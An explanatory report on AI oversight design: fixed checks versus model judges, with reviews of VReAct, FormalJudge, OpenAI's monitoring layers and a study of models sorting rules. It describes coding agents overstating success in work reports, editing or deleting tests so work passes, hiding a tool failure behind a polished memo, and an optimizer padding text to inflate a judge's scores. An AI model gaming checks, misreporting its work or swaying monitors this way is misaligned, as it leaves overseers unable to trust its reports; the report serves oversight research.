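# Separating computed facts from model-generated advice in AI-assisted oversight

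## What is a computed fact, and what is model-generated advice?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, browse the web or send messages. Overseeing an agent means finding out what it did, judging whether that was acceptable, and stopping or correcting it if it was not. Agents produce more activity than people can read, so other AI systems now do much of this work and report their findings to a human reviewer. One design rule for such systems is to use ordinary code for whatever it can settle, show the reviewer those results as facts, and label anything a language model concludes as advice.

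### How AI systems oversee other AI systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government's technology department, described current practice in three publications of 2 December 2026. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitoring prevents harm when it detects worrying behaviour, such as a mistake, an unauthorised action or an unapproved strategy, and triggers an automated safeguard or a human review. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common to use a language model as the monitor, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text the model writes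 as it works), or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. Many of the techniques are new, and AISI concedes that their limits are poorly understood.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal monitoring in order. The first layer is activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal numerical state. They are followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, a human response.

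In a typical setup, the software around an agent writes a session record, which is a log of the agent's actions and their results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this log a transcript, trace or trajectory, and includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in it. Fixed checks and a model judge then examine the record. A fixed check, or deterministic check, is a program that applies a set rule to stated data and returns a verdict. For example, it might run a test suite, compare two dates or look for changes in a file. A model judge is a language model that assesses another system's work, and is usually called a monitor when it watches an agent in use. The results go to the reviewer, who decides whether to approve the work, reject it or look further.

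Both kinds of examiner can flag acceptable work (a false alarm) or pass unacceptable work (a miss). Reviewers' characteristic error is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without enough independent checking. If a model's opinion and a test result appear on the screen in the same form, without labels, the reviewer can't tell which one needs a second look.

Anthropic compares three kinds of grader for testing agents before release. Code-based graders are fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug, but they lack nuance and are brittle when valid work departs from the expected pattern. Model-based graders can handle open-ended tasks and free-form text, but they cost more than code, vary from run to run, and need calibration against human graders before anyone can rely on their accuracy. Human graders set the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive.

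A computed fact is a result that ordinary code derives from a record, the same way every time. Advice is any finding, summary, score or recommendation that a language model produces, however certain it sounds. The difference is in how the result is produced, so advice is often correct, and a computed fact can be wrong if its rule or data is wrong.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program. The program has 214 automated tests, each of which runs part of it and compares the result with the expected one. When the agent finishes, it reports that all 214 tests pass and that it changed no test files.

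The oversight system copies the finished code to a clean machine and reruns the tests, and 212 pass. It compares the files with their versions from before the agent started, and one test file differs. It then sends the session record to a model judge, which classifies the edit as legitimate with confidence 0.92.

| Statement | Where it comes from | Category |
|---|---|---|
| All 214 tests pass | The agent's report | Agent's own claim |
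| The agent changed no test files | The agent's report | Agent's own claim |
| 212 tests pass on a clean rerun | The test runner | Computed fact |
| One test file differs from its earlier version | The file comparison | Computed fact |
| The edit was legitimate | The model judge | Advice |
| Confidence 0.92 | The model judge | Advice |

The judge's confidence score is model-generated, although its two decimals make it look like a measurement. The judge produced the number in the same way as it produced the word "legitimate". Code can confirm that the judge returned 0.92, but that is a fact about the judge. The score's value as evidence about the edit depends on the judge's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often its statements prove right.

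The agent's claims also come from a language model, so they should be given no more weight than advice. They need their own category because they come from the party under review and are what the oversight is meant to check. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may end its session by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Reports of this kind go wrong often enough to make the invented case realistic. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real developer conversations with coding agents, and annotated 435 work reports from them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports, or 37.24%. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the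 records supported, so the rate includes more than outright falsehoods. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had disputed and agents had then conceded were wrong, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. One agent, asked to deal with missing database tables, added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and met the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did. A check for the edit alone would have passed, since the agent had made the edit it described.

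In the invented case, the computed facts contradict both of the agent's claims but leave other questions unanswered. The two missing passes could be tests that failed, tests that need a service the clean machine lacks, or tests that no longer exist after the edit. A fuller printout would list them by name. The file comparison shows that a file differs, but the reviewer also needs a log entry for the edit to attribute the difference to the agent. Comparing files cannot settle whether the edit was legitimate. The old test may have expected behaviour that the company had asked the agent to change, or the agent may have removed a condition that its own code could not meet. The judge's opinion on this is useful because it draws on the surrounding record, but if the edit weakened the test, the judge's verdict is a miss. If the edit was proper, a rule that rejects every change to a test file would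 raise a false alarm, even though the file had changed.

### Reasons for keeping the two apart

A fixed check gives the same result for the same input. Anyone who doubts the figure of 212 can rerun the tests on the same files in the same environment. A model judge can give different results for the same input, even at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts and decide which was better, then repeated the run with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts.

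Other judges are more consistent than that. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports tests of four judges from the Gemini and Claude families. The share of verdicts that varied ranged from 0.13% for the most consistent judge to between 5% and 10% for the least consistent, but it was about 40% on close calls. Both studies concern judges that rank one model against another, so the rates may not apply to judges that read session records. The rate for close calls is still troubling, because reviewers most need a consistent verdict when a case is disputed.

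There is some evidence on the other side. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on systems that automatically improve prompts for contract review and code assessment, notes that rerunning an unchanged set of test cases typically changed the total by at most one case. But Yorke's experiment shows that a steady total can hide many reversals in individual cases. A repeatable check can also be wrong, since a bad rule gives the same wrong answer every time.

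Persuasive wording also cannot change the result of a fixed check. In the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) writes that with a test, "no amount of eloquent reasoning changes the verdict". Wording does affect model judges. In a field report, Wahi describes an optimizer, a language model that rewrote prompts to obtain higher scores, which padded every explanation with vocabulary that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Appearances can also mislead a judge when there is no adversary. In the same report, a judge gave four points out of five to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive.

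The coding example has this weakness, since the session record may well include the agent's explanation of why it edited the test file, and the judge reads that explanation before ruling on the edit. The test runner does not use that explanation, but an agent can still defeat a fixed check by changing what it measures. Roitman calls deleting a failing test the simplest cheat. A count of passing tests is therefore much more useful alongside a file comparison.

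Errors in a fixed check are also easier to trace and repair, because someone can find the faulty line, correct it, and rerun old cases to confirm the correction. A model judge's instructions are ordinary prose, and rewording them has uncertain effects. Wahi describes six rounds of work on a judge that scored the quality of 54 code repositories. At first, its scores exactly matched the reference scores 46.3% of the time. Four rounds of tighter definitions, score caps and verification steps left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%. The last round kept the scoring criteria unchanged but made the judge write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. This is modest evidence, from one judge on one benchmark, and people had directly scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, while a calibrated model supplied the other reference scores. It is consistent with the general complaint that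 engineers have no single place to fix a judge's errors.

Wahi concludes that the judge should be "demoted from oracle to advisor". The system applies a proposed change only if the change passes both the mechanical checks and the judge's review. It then measures the pass rate again and withdraws the change if the rate has fallen. The judge cannot overrule a mechanical rejection, but it can veto a change that passes the mechanical checks. Advice to a human reviewer is weaker, since the reviewer can approve or reject a change regardless of the advice.

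Model judges still have a role. Wahi regards them as the only option for evaluating meaning at scale, and Roitman would reserve them for criteria that no mechanical check can verify. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in session records, recommends an explicit boundary, where code checks things like the syntax of a data file and a model assesses things like subjective language. Drawing that boundary is harder than it sounds, and *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) presents evidence that language models cannot be trusted to draw it alone.

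### What a computed fact leaves out

A test result can be computed correctly and still mislead. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents extend a program in stages, each checked by a hidden set of tests. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of the stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on the agent's own tests was almost no evidence that the work was right. Even when the agent's own tests were failing at the end of a stage, the work passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time. Results were worst in stages that came right after a failed one. Of the 713 such stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

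In every one of those cases, "the tests passed" would have been true, but the agents had chosen the tests themselves and chosen them poorly. Faulty scoring code and faulty labels can spoil a computed result just as badly, and Wahi found both. In the invented example, the tests belong to the company, so the figure of 212 carries more weight than a result from an agent's own tests would, except for the one edited file.

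A careful display would therefore state the conditions under which the 212 tests passed: this version of the code, this environment, and the test files as the agent left them. If the edit loosened a test, at least one of those passes may not be evidence that the code works. The system can check this by restoring the original test file and rerunning the suite, so the reviewer need not rely on the judge's 0.92.

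## How are oversight systems built to keep the two apart?

An oversight system must read evidence, apply a rule to it and reach a binding verdict. Code, a language model or a person can do each of these jobs, and the main designs divide them differently. In the simplest design, fixed checks decide and a model only comments. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes an agent that cannot continue until its work has passed fixed checks and, in some versions, a model judge. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to extract small facts from a session record and a logic solver to combine them. OpenAI relies largely on models to monitor its own agents, with people responding at the end.

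| Design | Who reads the evidence | Who applies the rule | Whose verdict binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks with a commenting model | Code | Code | The fixed checks', unless a reviewer overrides them |
| VReAct | Code, then sometimes a model | Code for fixed checks, a model for judgment questions | Either one's, because a controller enforces both on the agent |
| FormalJudge | Code for structured data, a model for the rest | A solver, using formulas that a model wrote | The solver's, in the main design |
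| OpenAI's monitoring | Small detectors, then models | Mostly models | The human responders' |

### Fixed checks that decide, with a model that comments

In the invented coding case, the company could adopt two rules: all 214 tests must pass on a clean rerun, and no test file may differ from its earlier version. Code reads the results, applies both rules and blocks the change, because only 212 tests passed and one test file differs. A language model then reads the session record and writes a note for the reviewer about what the agent was trying to do and whether the edit looks legitimate. The note cannot lift the block, but the reviewer can, and she will know exactly which rules she is overriding.

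This separation holds only if the checks never depend on the model's output. Suppose the company adds a rule that approves an edited test file whenever the judge's confidence exceeds 0.9. Code would apply the rule consistently, but the approval would depend on the judge's opinion. The checks also need evidence that the agent could not have written. Attested fields provide this evidence because they are log entries that the infrastructure writes and the agent cannot alter.

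A model that only comments can do little harm, but some of its comments may not be acted on. If the agent has deleted a safety warning and no rule covers warnings, the change passes unless the reviewer reads the comment and acts on it. A judge with a veto, like the one in Wahi's system, could block that change. Adding such a judge can only reduce the number of changes that pass, so it may stop some bad changes that the rules miss and also block some good ones. If approval from either the judge or the tests were enough, a persuasive explanation could lead the judge to approve a change that had failed a test.

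### VReAct: verdicts that the agent must obey

Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, in which a language model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result and repeats. The same model chooses the strategy, picks and formats each action, and decides whether the result is good enough. Afoud and Wu object that nothing outside this loop can reject its output. A stuck agent therefore keeps going until it hits a limit on steps or spending, and the software that called it gets either a plausible answer or nothing.

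Their remedy borrows from the V-model, a scheme in software engineering that pairs each stage of design with a matching stage of testing. They set four conditions for what they call a verification act:

- **Externality.** The verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work.
- **Authority.** A controller, written as ordinary program logic, enforces the verdict, so the agent cannot ignore it.
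- **Pairing.** Each verifier inspects work at one level of the specification, so a rejection shows where the fault came in.
- **Bounded termination.** Each level allows a fixed number of rejections. After that the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

Oversight systems use three kinds of component to separate computed facts from model-generated advice. A gate is a fixed check, such as a pattern match, a compiler or a test runner. A judge is a model that answers one question no gate can settle, and it receives only work that has passed the gates. A guard controls the loop, for example by blocking a repeated search, but doesn't assess correctness.

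Afoud and Wu show how the levels would apply to a coding task in which timestamps lose their time zone. At the lowest level, gates check that each edit applies cleanly, that the file still parses and that the edit's own tests pass. At the middle level, the rest of the test suite runs, and three tests fail because they expected the old format. The controller then sends the agent back to its plan, since the edits were correct individually but wrong in combination. At the top level, the originally failing test runs again, and a model acting as judge considers whether the patch fixes the problem or only satisfies the test. A model also handles the similar question about the edited test file in the invented case.

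The authority condition departs from the rule that model conclusions are advice, because in VReAct a judge's rejection stops the agent just as a gate's does. Afoud and Wu say that the judge has authority because the controller enforces its verdict, and they do not assume that the model is reliable. The verdict can bind the agent and still serve as advice to a person, provided that the person can see what produced the rejection. The system's planned output contains the answer or refusal, the level of the last rejection and the evidence inspected. A reviewer would also need to know whether the rejection came from a gate or a judge.

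The pilot study tested only part of the design. It used five questions from the MuSiQue benchmark, each requiring four facts in sequence. The agent searched twenty paragraphs per question, most of them distractors. The same small 8-billion-parameter model filled every role, at temperature zero. The five versions of the system had the following results over 47 runs.

| Version | Runs | Correct | Declined or cut off | Crashed |
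|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gates and guards | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gates, guards and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Gates, guards, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Eight of the gates' 24 rejections led to corrections, as did one of the judges' three. A correction here means that the agent retried and the system accepted its new, different answer, which may still have been wrong. The judge did catch an agent submitting a literal placeholder instead of an answer, which had passed all seven answer gates. A new gate to catch this error took only three lines of code. Afoud and Wu suggest running a judge during development, turning the errors it repeatedly catches into gates, and keeping it in live use only for questions of meaning.

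The judge that reviewed plans was weak, but its decisions were binding. It rejected all five plans it saw, typically because the plan did not guarantee that two things were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so rewriting the plan could never satisfy this objection. The system then stopped planning and treated each question as a single task. This happened to help, because runs without a plan succeeded far more often.

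The pilot does not establish that verification caused the difference between none and eight correct answers. The plain agents failed by calling the same tool over and over, and the guard against repeated actions might have prevented that without any gate. Afoud and Wu identify this confound themselves, and their first planned experiment is to separate gates from guards. They also report that the second pass through the questions exactly reproduced the first for both versions with gates but no judges, so eight out of ten amounts to only four questions out of five. The single success in ten for the version with a planner seems inconsistent with that report, since two identical passes should give an even number.

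No version gave a confidently wrong answer, so the pilot did not test the error that most worries reviewers. Informal runs with larger models did produce fluent but unsupported answers. The answer judge rejected some that no gate had stopped, for instance because the evidence was about a different person.

One pilot question shows how such errors get past gates. The task was to name the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of a continent for England, and the agent had to work out the continent from another man's birthplace. The correct answer was Sebastian Cabot. The agent found the birthplace, Guadalajara, but then named the wrong navigator and, in the next step, settled on James Cook. Every gate passed these results because each was the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. The third step was meant to find an explorer of a region, but the second step had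 supplied a person instead of a region. A middle-level gate could have caught the mismatch by comparing types, but the pilot did not include that level.

### FormalJudge: small facts and a solver

VReAct sends whole questions of meaning to a judge, while FormalJudge breaks them into smaller ones, on the theory that a language model answers small questions better than it weighs many conditions together. Zhou and colleagues divide the process into four phases.

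In the first phase, a model breaks the user's instruction into small facts to look for in the session record, each of which should be answerable with a yes or a no. In the second, code reads structured data, such as prices and dates, and a model answers the remaining questions, seeing only the part of the record relevant to each. The third phase turns the requirements into formulas in Dafny, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs. In the fourth, the only entirely deterministic phase, a solver called Z3 checks whether the formulas hold.

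Their worked example is a trip to Paris. The user sets a budget of $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 that starts on 15 March. The system extracts the total cost, the budget, the two dates and the fact that there is a flight, and tests two formulas:

- total cost ≤ budget, which gives 750 ≤ 800 and is true
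- flight booked ⇒ hotel start ≥ arrival, which gives 15 March ≥ 16 March and is false

The arrow means "if the first part is true, the second must be true as well". Both formulas have to hold, so the solver rejects the trip. The rejection is correct, but the second formula does not match the user's instruction, which required the hotel stay to start on the arrival day. The formula also accepts any later day.

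| Hotel starts | User's instruction | Published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Broken | Fails |
| 16 March | Met | Passes |
| 20 March | Broken | Passes |

The solver would approve a hotel booked from 20 March if the cost stayed within budget, even though the traveller would have no room for four nights. Replacing "≥" with "=" fixes the rule. The solver could not have found the mistake, because it receives the instruction only as a formula. The published case would not have exposed it either, since the wrong and right formulas both reject 15 March. Someone has to compare the formula with the user's words or test it on bookings that should fail in different ways.

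Zhou and colleagues describe the verdicts as mathematical guarantees. The guarantee covers the step from facts and formulas to a verdict, and they acknowledge that the remaining errors come mainly from the models that break down instructions and extract facts. The solver may have little to do, as a case from their deception tests shows. A user asked an agent to read a PDF about media ethics and summarise its three most contentious dilemmas. The reading tool returned an error, but the agent still wrote a polished memo on three dilemmas, without mentioning the failure. A plain model judge classified this as honest, as did a judge prompted to reason step by step. FormalJudge classified it as deceptive, using a rule with three conditions: a tool had an error, the output was substantive, and the agent disclosed no problem.

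FormalJudge argues for Dafny over Python because Dafny can prove a property for all possible inputs, but the program in this case only combines three fixed values, which any programming language could do. Asking whether the tool had failed was the more important step, because it directed attention away from the quality of the memo. FormalJudge used a model to answer even that question, although a line of code could have read the success flag in the log.

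The claim that the design is immune to persuasion also needs qualifying. The solver never reads the agent's prose, but the model that extracts facts often does. For instance, it reads the agent's final answer and intermediate steps to decide whether an output is substantive. A misleading passage could lead the model to extract a false fact, and the solver would then reason correctly from it.

Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 16.6% over model judges across three benchmarks and seven agent models. Their published scores show an average gain of 17.7 percentage points over a plain model judge, though the gain varies by task.

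| Benchmark | Gain over a plain model judge | Gain over a judge that writes Python checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe actions) | 16.3 points | 9.8 points |
| VitaBench (users' constraints) | 8.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Deceivers (faked results) | 28.3 points | 19.0 points |

The comparison with Python is more informative because both systems can use code to combine conditions. But it doesn't isolate the solver's effect. That would require a version in which Python, or a model, combined the same extracted facts, and the main results don't include one.

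The verdicts treated as correct also came from language models. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3.0-Pro and Claude-4.5-Opus each assessed every session record three times, and the majority verdict became the "ground truth". In this report's terms, the accuracy scores therefore measure agreement with model-generated advice. Claude-4.5-Opus was also the judge model for both FormalJudge and the plain judges in the main comparison, so the overlap does not explain FormalJudge's lead. However, an error shared by the three models would count as a correct answer.

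The appendices describe the labelling differently for two of the benchmarks. For VitaBench, Claude-4.5-Opus alone supplied the labels. For Deceivers, the researchers broke the agent's tools and labelled a run deceptive if the agent then gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. FormalJudge applied almost word for word the same rule to the media ethics memo. The largest gains therefore come from a test in which the system had been given something close to the labelling rule. The same caution applies to the finding that a 7-billion-parameter judge could detect deception by 72-billion-parameter agents with over 90% accuracy, since that experiment also used Deceivers.

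A further experiment returned the system's findings to the agents and let them try again. Over three rounds of correction, Claude-4.5-Opus rose from 70.7% to 99.8% on Agent-SafetyBench, the best result. Qwen-14B rose from 34.3% to 74.2%, and Qwen-7B from 30.8% to only 49.4%. Feedback based on two ordinary prompting methods took Claude-4.5-Opus to 83.5% and 85.5%, about half the gain it made with the system's findings. Precise feedback helps an agent that is trying to comply, but the agents also received the Dafny specification with the list of violations, so some of the gain may come from fitting the answer to the rule. For example, an agent shown the Paris formula could satisfy it with a hotel from 20 March.

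The VitaBench version leaves unclear which component determines the final verdict. Zhou and colleagues list its parts as a Dafny model, a semantic model and an "Aggregator LLM". If the aggregator can outweigh the solver's result, the final verdict is advice, even though a solver contributed to it.

### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

VReAct and FormalJudge work best when someone can state the requirement in advance. Misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended, can seldom be defined by a list of conditions to check, so the monitoring system that OpenAI described in October 2026 depends much more on judgment.

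The activation probes form Layer 0. A probe does arithmetic on recorded numbers, so its score is a computed fact. Reading the score as a sign of misconduct is an inference, since it depends on whether the pattern it detects accompanies misconduct. Layers 1 and 2, a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, examine recorded data but rely on model judgment. Layer 3 is an automated investigation. Any log entries it retrieves are recorded data, but a model's account of them is advice.

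OpenAI doesn't give any of the layers a name that suggests a fixed check, but ordinary security software can still provide such checks, for example by recording that an agent contacted a forbidden address. That record would help a responder who has to decide quickly whether to believe a model's account of what happened.

Adding layers of judgment does not necessarily make a verdict more reliable. If each layer examines only what the one before it flagged, later layers never receive the problems that an earlier one missed. Two such layers that each catch 90% of the real problems they examine would together catch 81%, assuming their errors are independent. They would also discard many false alarms, which is usually why systems are arranged this way. If every layer examines all the traffic and any one of them can raise an alert, the system misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms.

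OpenAI evaluates its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors. Investigators already know what happened in the recorded incidents, so they can count what the system missed. But these incidents overrepresent kinds of misconduct that people have already noticed, and auditing ordinary traffic can help correct for that.

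### Verified, rejected or unresolved

All of these designs have to deal with missing evidence. A system that can only pass or fail a piece of work must file a missing log under one or the other, and either choice misinforms the reviewer. A three-outcome verdict avoids this:

- **Verified** means that every required check ran and passed.
- **Rejected** means that at least one required check ran and failed.
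- **Unresolved** means that no check failed, but at least one could not run or lacked the evidence it needed.

In the invented case, the rule that all 214 tests must pass is rejected if two tests ran and failed, but unresolved if those two never ran because the clean machine had no database. When the rule is unresolved, nobody yet knows whether the code works, and the sensible next step is to supply a database and rerun the tests. A display that reported "212 of 214 passed" in both situations would hide the difference.

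An oversight system fails closed if it withholds approval when evidence is missing or a check breaks, and fails open if it lets the work through. Under a system that fails closed, both rejected and unresolved work stay blocked. Rejected work can return to the agent with the name of the failed rule, while unresolved work needs more evidence or a person's decision.

A system can fail open by accident. FormalJudge's formula for a meal order requires that the food does not contain an allergen, and most of its facts are yes-or-no answers. If a restaurant lists no ingredients, a model asked whether the meal contains nuts may answer no because it finds no mention of them, and the meal then passes. The deception rule has the same weakness. If the log of tool calls is missing, a model may report that no tool had an error, and the agent will appear honest. In both cases the solver applies the formula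 correctly to a fact that should have been "unknown".

One repair is to allow "unknown" as a value and carry it through the logic. The negation of an unknown is still unknown. When several conditions must all hold, a single failure rejects the work, and if none fail but at least one is unknown, the result is unresolved. Another repair is to write the rule to require positive evidence, for example that an ingredient list exists and the allergen is not on it.

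VReAct comes closer to a three-outcome verdict because it returns either an accepted answer or an abstention with a stated cause. In the pilot, whenever a version with gates abstained on a final answer, it was because a gate had found no answer to assess, so those cases are unresolved. The tally also records abstentions for the plain agents, but only because the test software cut them off at twelve steps. An unresolved verdict is much more useful when it includes the reason, because a missing document, a broken check and an exhausted budget call for different responses.

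Even a verified result is only as reliable as the checks behind it. The hotel from 20 March would count as verified under the published formula, with no evidence missing and nothing broken. The label "unresolved" is right when the system detects that something is missing, but it doesn't protect against a wrong rule.

Failing closed also has drawbacks. In ten runs, the version of VReAct with gates and a planner gave no wrong answers but declined to answer nine times, and few people would want to use it. Afoud and Wu therefore report the share of questions answered alongside correct answers, silent errors and abstentions. For a monitor that watches an agent at work, failing closed means pausing the agent when the monitor stops responding. Pausing halfway through a database update could itself cause damage, so it is safer to require a working monitor before the update begins.

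## Who decides which rules a fixed check can settle?

Suppose a financial regulator requires firms to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check whether a firm met the deadline by comparing two timestamps and consulting a calendar. Deciding whether the conflict is material takes judgment, because it depends on how much the conflict would matter to a reasonable investor. Someone has to decide which conditions to give to code before any checking begins. If they include materiality, the reviewer will see a judgment presented as a computed fact.

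Checking the deadline also takes some human judgment. If the three days run from when the firm learned of the conflict, the code needs a log entry that marks that moment, and a person has to decide which event counts as learning of it.

Lawyers call this the distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992) explains in *Rules Versus Standards* that lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards. Rules typically take more effort to create, and standards take more effort to interpret and apply. An agent may meet the same condition thousands of times a day, so writing a precise rule once is often worth the effort.

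But a precise rule can miss the standard's purpose. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission consider a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%. Its managers and auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because none exceeds 5%, a common rule of thumb. The staff accept such a threshold as a first step but not as a substitute for a full analysis. An error below 5% could be material if it turned a loss into a profit or concealed an unlawful transaction, and managers could also keep deliberate misstatements just below the threshold. Code could test for a loss that became a profit, but the staff say their list of considerations isn't exhaustive, so a program that checked every item on it still couldn't settle materiality.

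Psychologists similarly distinguish actuarial judgment, which follows a fixed formula, from clinical judgment, in which an expert weighs the evidence mentally. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* in 1989 that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. A formula can therefore be the better tool even for a question with no exact answer. Its output is still a prediction, and a display that presents it as settled fact hides its error rate.

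### Over-claiming and under-claiming

*Not Self-Decidable*, a study by Anthony Rhodes of the company Confidential Core AI, uses the disclosure rule to show two ways to sort conditions wrongly. Over-claiming means treating a condition that needs judgment as if a fixed check could settle it. For example, a check for materiality might clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict. Under-claiming means sending a condition to a model judge when a fixed check could settle it, such as a comparison of two dates.

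When a rule that a fixed check could settle is sent to a model instead (under-claiming), the extra calls can be counted on the bill. There is no such record of over-claiming, which means using a fixed check for a rule that needs judgment. The check runs without error, returns a pass and never refers the case to a judge or a person. The reviewer then finds the result among the computed facts, which she has the least reason to recheck. Escalating hard cases does not help, because the system has already classified this one as easy. The error repeats on every action the check covers.

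### How four models sorted 832 predicates

Rhodes tested whether language models can do the sorting themselves, using 832 predicates from six collections of text. Two collections contained clear cases. One had 120 instructions from the IFEval benchmark that a program can verify, and the other had 80 open-ended tasks from MT-Bench, where the quality of an answer is a matter of judgment. Another 175 predicates came from the EU AI Act, 56 from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, and 73 from the rules of a deployed credit agent. The remaining 328 were synthetic, with known answers.

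Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each labelled every predicate as decidable or as needing judgment. The instructions defined a predicate as decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it exactly from stated facts, without interpretation, and did not allow hedging. Rhodes repeated the exercise with different instructions and wordings, for a total of about 22,000 labels.

The main measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

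κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Of the 231 predicates of regulatory text, GPT-4o labelled 41 decidable and Llama labelled 145 decidable. They gave the same label to 123 predicates, or 53.2%. Two labellers choosing at random at those rates would agree on 41.8%, so kappa is (0.532 − 0.418) ÷ (1 − 0.418), or about 0.20. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.65 among people who classified judicial reasoning as formalistic or not, a level described as "substantial agreement" on a widely used scale.

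Across all pairs of models, kappa was 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases and 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text. The low figures are hard to interpret because kappa can't be high when two labellers use a label at very different rates. GPT-4o labelled 41 predicates decidable and Llama labelled 145, so their kappa could be at most 0.23. All but two of GPT-4o's 41 were also among Llama's 145, so the two models seem to have treated similar predicates as the most mechanical but used different thresholds for labelling one decidable.

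In the published results, none of the four models tested leaned consistently in one direction, so a firm could not manage this by picking a cautious one.

| Model | Over-claimed, regulatory text | Under-claimed, regulatory text | Over-claimed, credit agent's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

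Over-claiming rates are calculated over the predicates that need judgment, and under-claiming rates over the decidable ones. GPT-4o over-claimed least on regulatory text and most on the agent's rules. All four models shifted towards over-claiming on those rules. Rhodes suggests this is because the rules read as mechanical, with conditions that name database fields.

Keeping only the predicates that all four models label decidable helps on regulatory text. Of 33 such predicates, 32 were decidable, but these were only about a fifth of all the decidable ones. On the credit agent's rules, all four models labeled 41 decidable, but seven of those were not. Opus, the most cautious model there, wrongly labeled seven decidable, so the other three models made the same seven mistakes.

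This last result depends on a labelling convention. The credit agent's rule set specifies how to grade each rule, and Rhodes counts 20 predicates marked for both code and a judge as needing judgment. That is defensible, because code alone would not settle them. If they were counted as decidable, only four judgment predicates would remain, and Opus over-claimed on one of them. At least 40 of the 41 unanimous labels would be right, and the panel would do about as well on the agent's rules as on regulation. Rhodes notes that the models' shift towards over-claiming remains under this count, but four predicates are very little evidence for it.

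The reference labels for regulatory text have a different problem, which is that a language model assigned them. If models can't sort predicates reliably, a model's labels are a poor standard for measuring their errors. The kappa figures avoid this problem because they compare the models only with one another. Rhodes also had a person sort 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' labels. Kappa between the models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, but this time all the models tended to under-claim. They over-claimed on 3% to 18% of the rules that needed judgment and under-claimed on 45% to 85% of the decidable ones. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because these were whole rules, which seldom reduce to a fixed procedure. It suggests that the direction of error depends on how finely the rules are divided.

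The models are also old. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and Anthropic has since retired the version of Sonnet that produced the labels. Rhodes later added a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. It over-claimed on 41% of the judgment predicates in regulatory text and 92% of those in the agent's rules. The extra deliberation evidently didn't help this model, but it had only 14 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how well current frontier models would sort the same predicates.

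### Why longer instructions and a reference judge failed

One objection is that the models may have disagreed because their instructions were vague. Rhodes tested this with longer instructions that included a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. Rhodes decided beforehand that the objection would gain support if the share of predicates without a unanimous label fell by more than five percentage points on a real corpus. The share fell from 65% to 34% on the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% on FINRA's guidance, so the test supported the objection.

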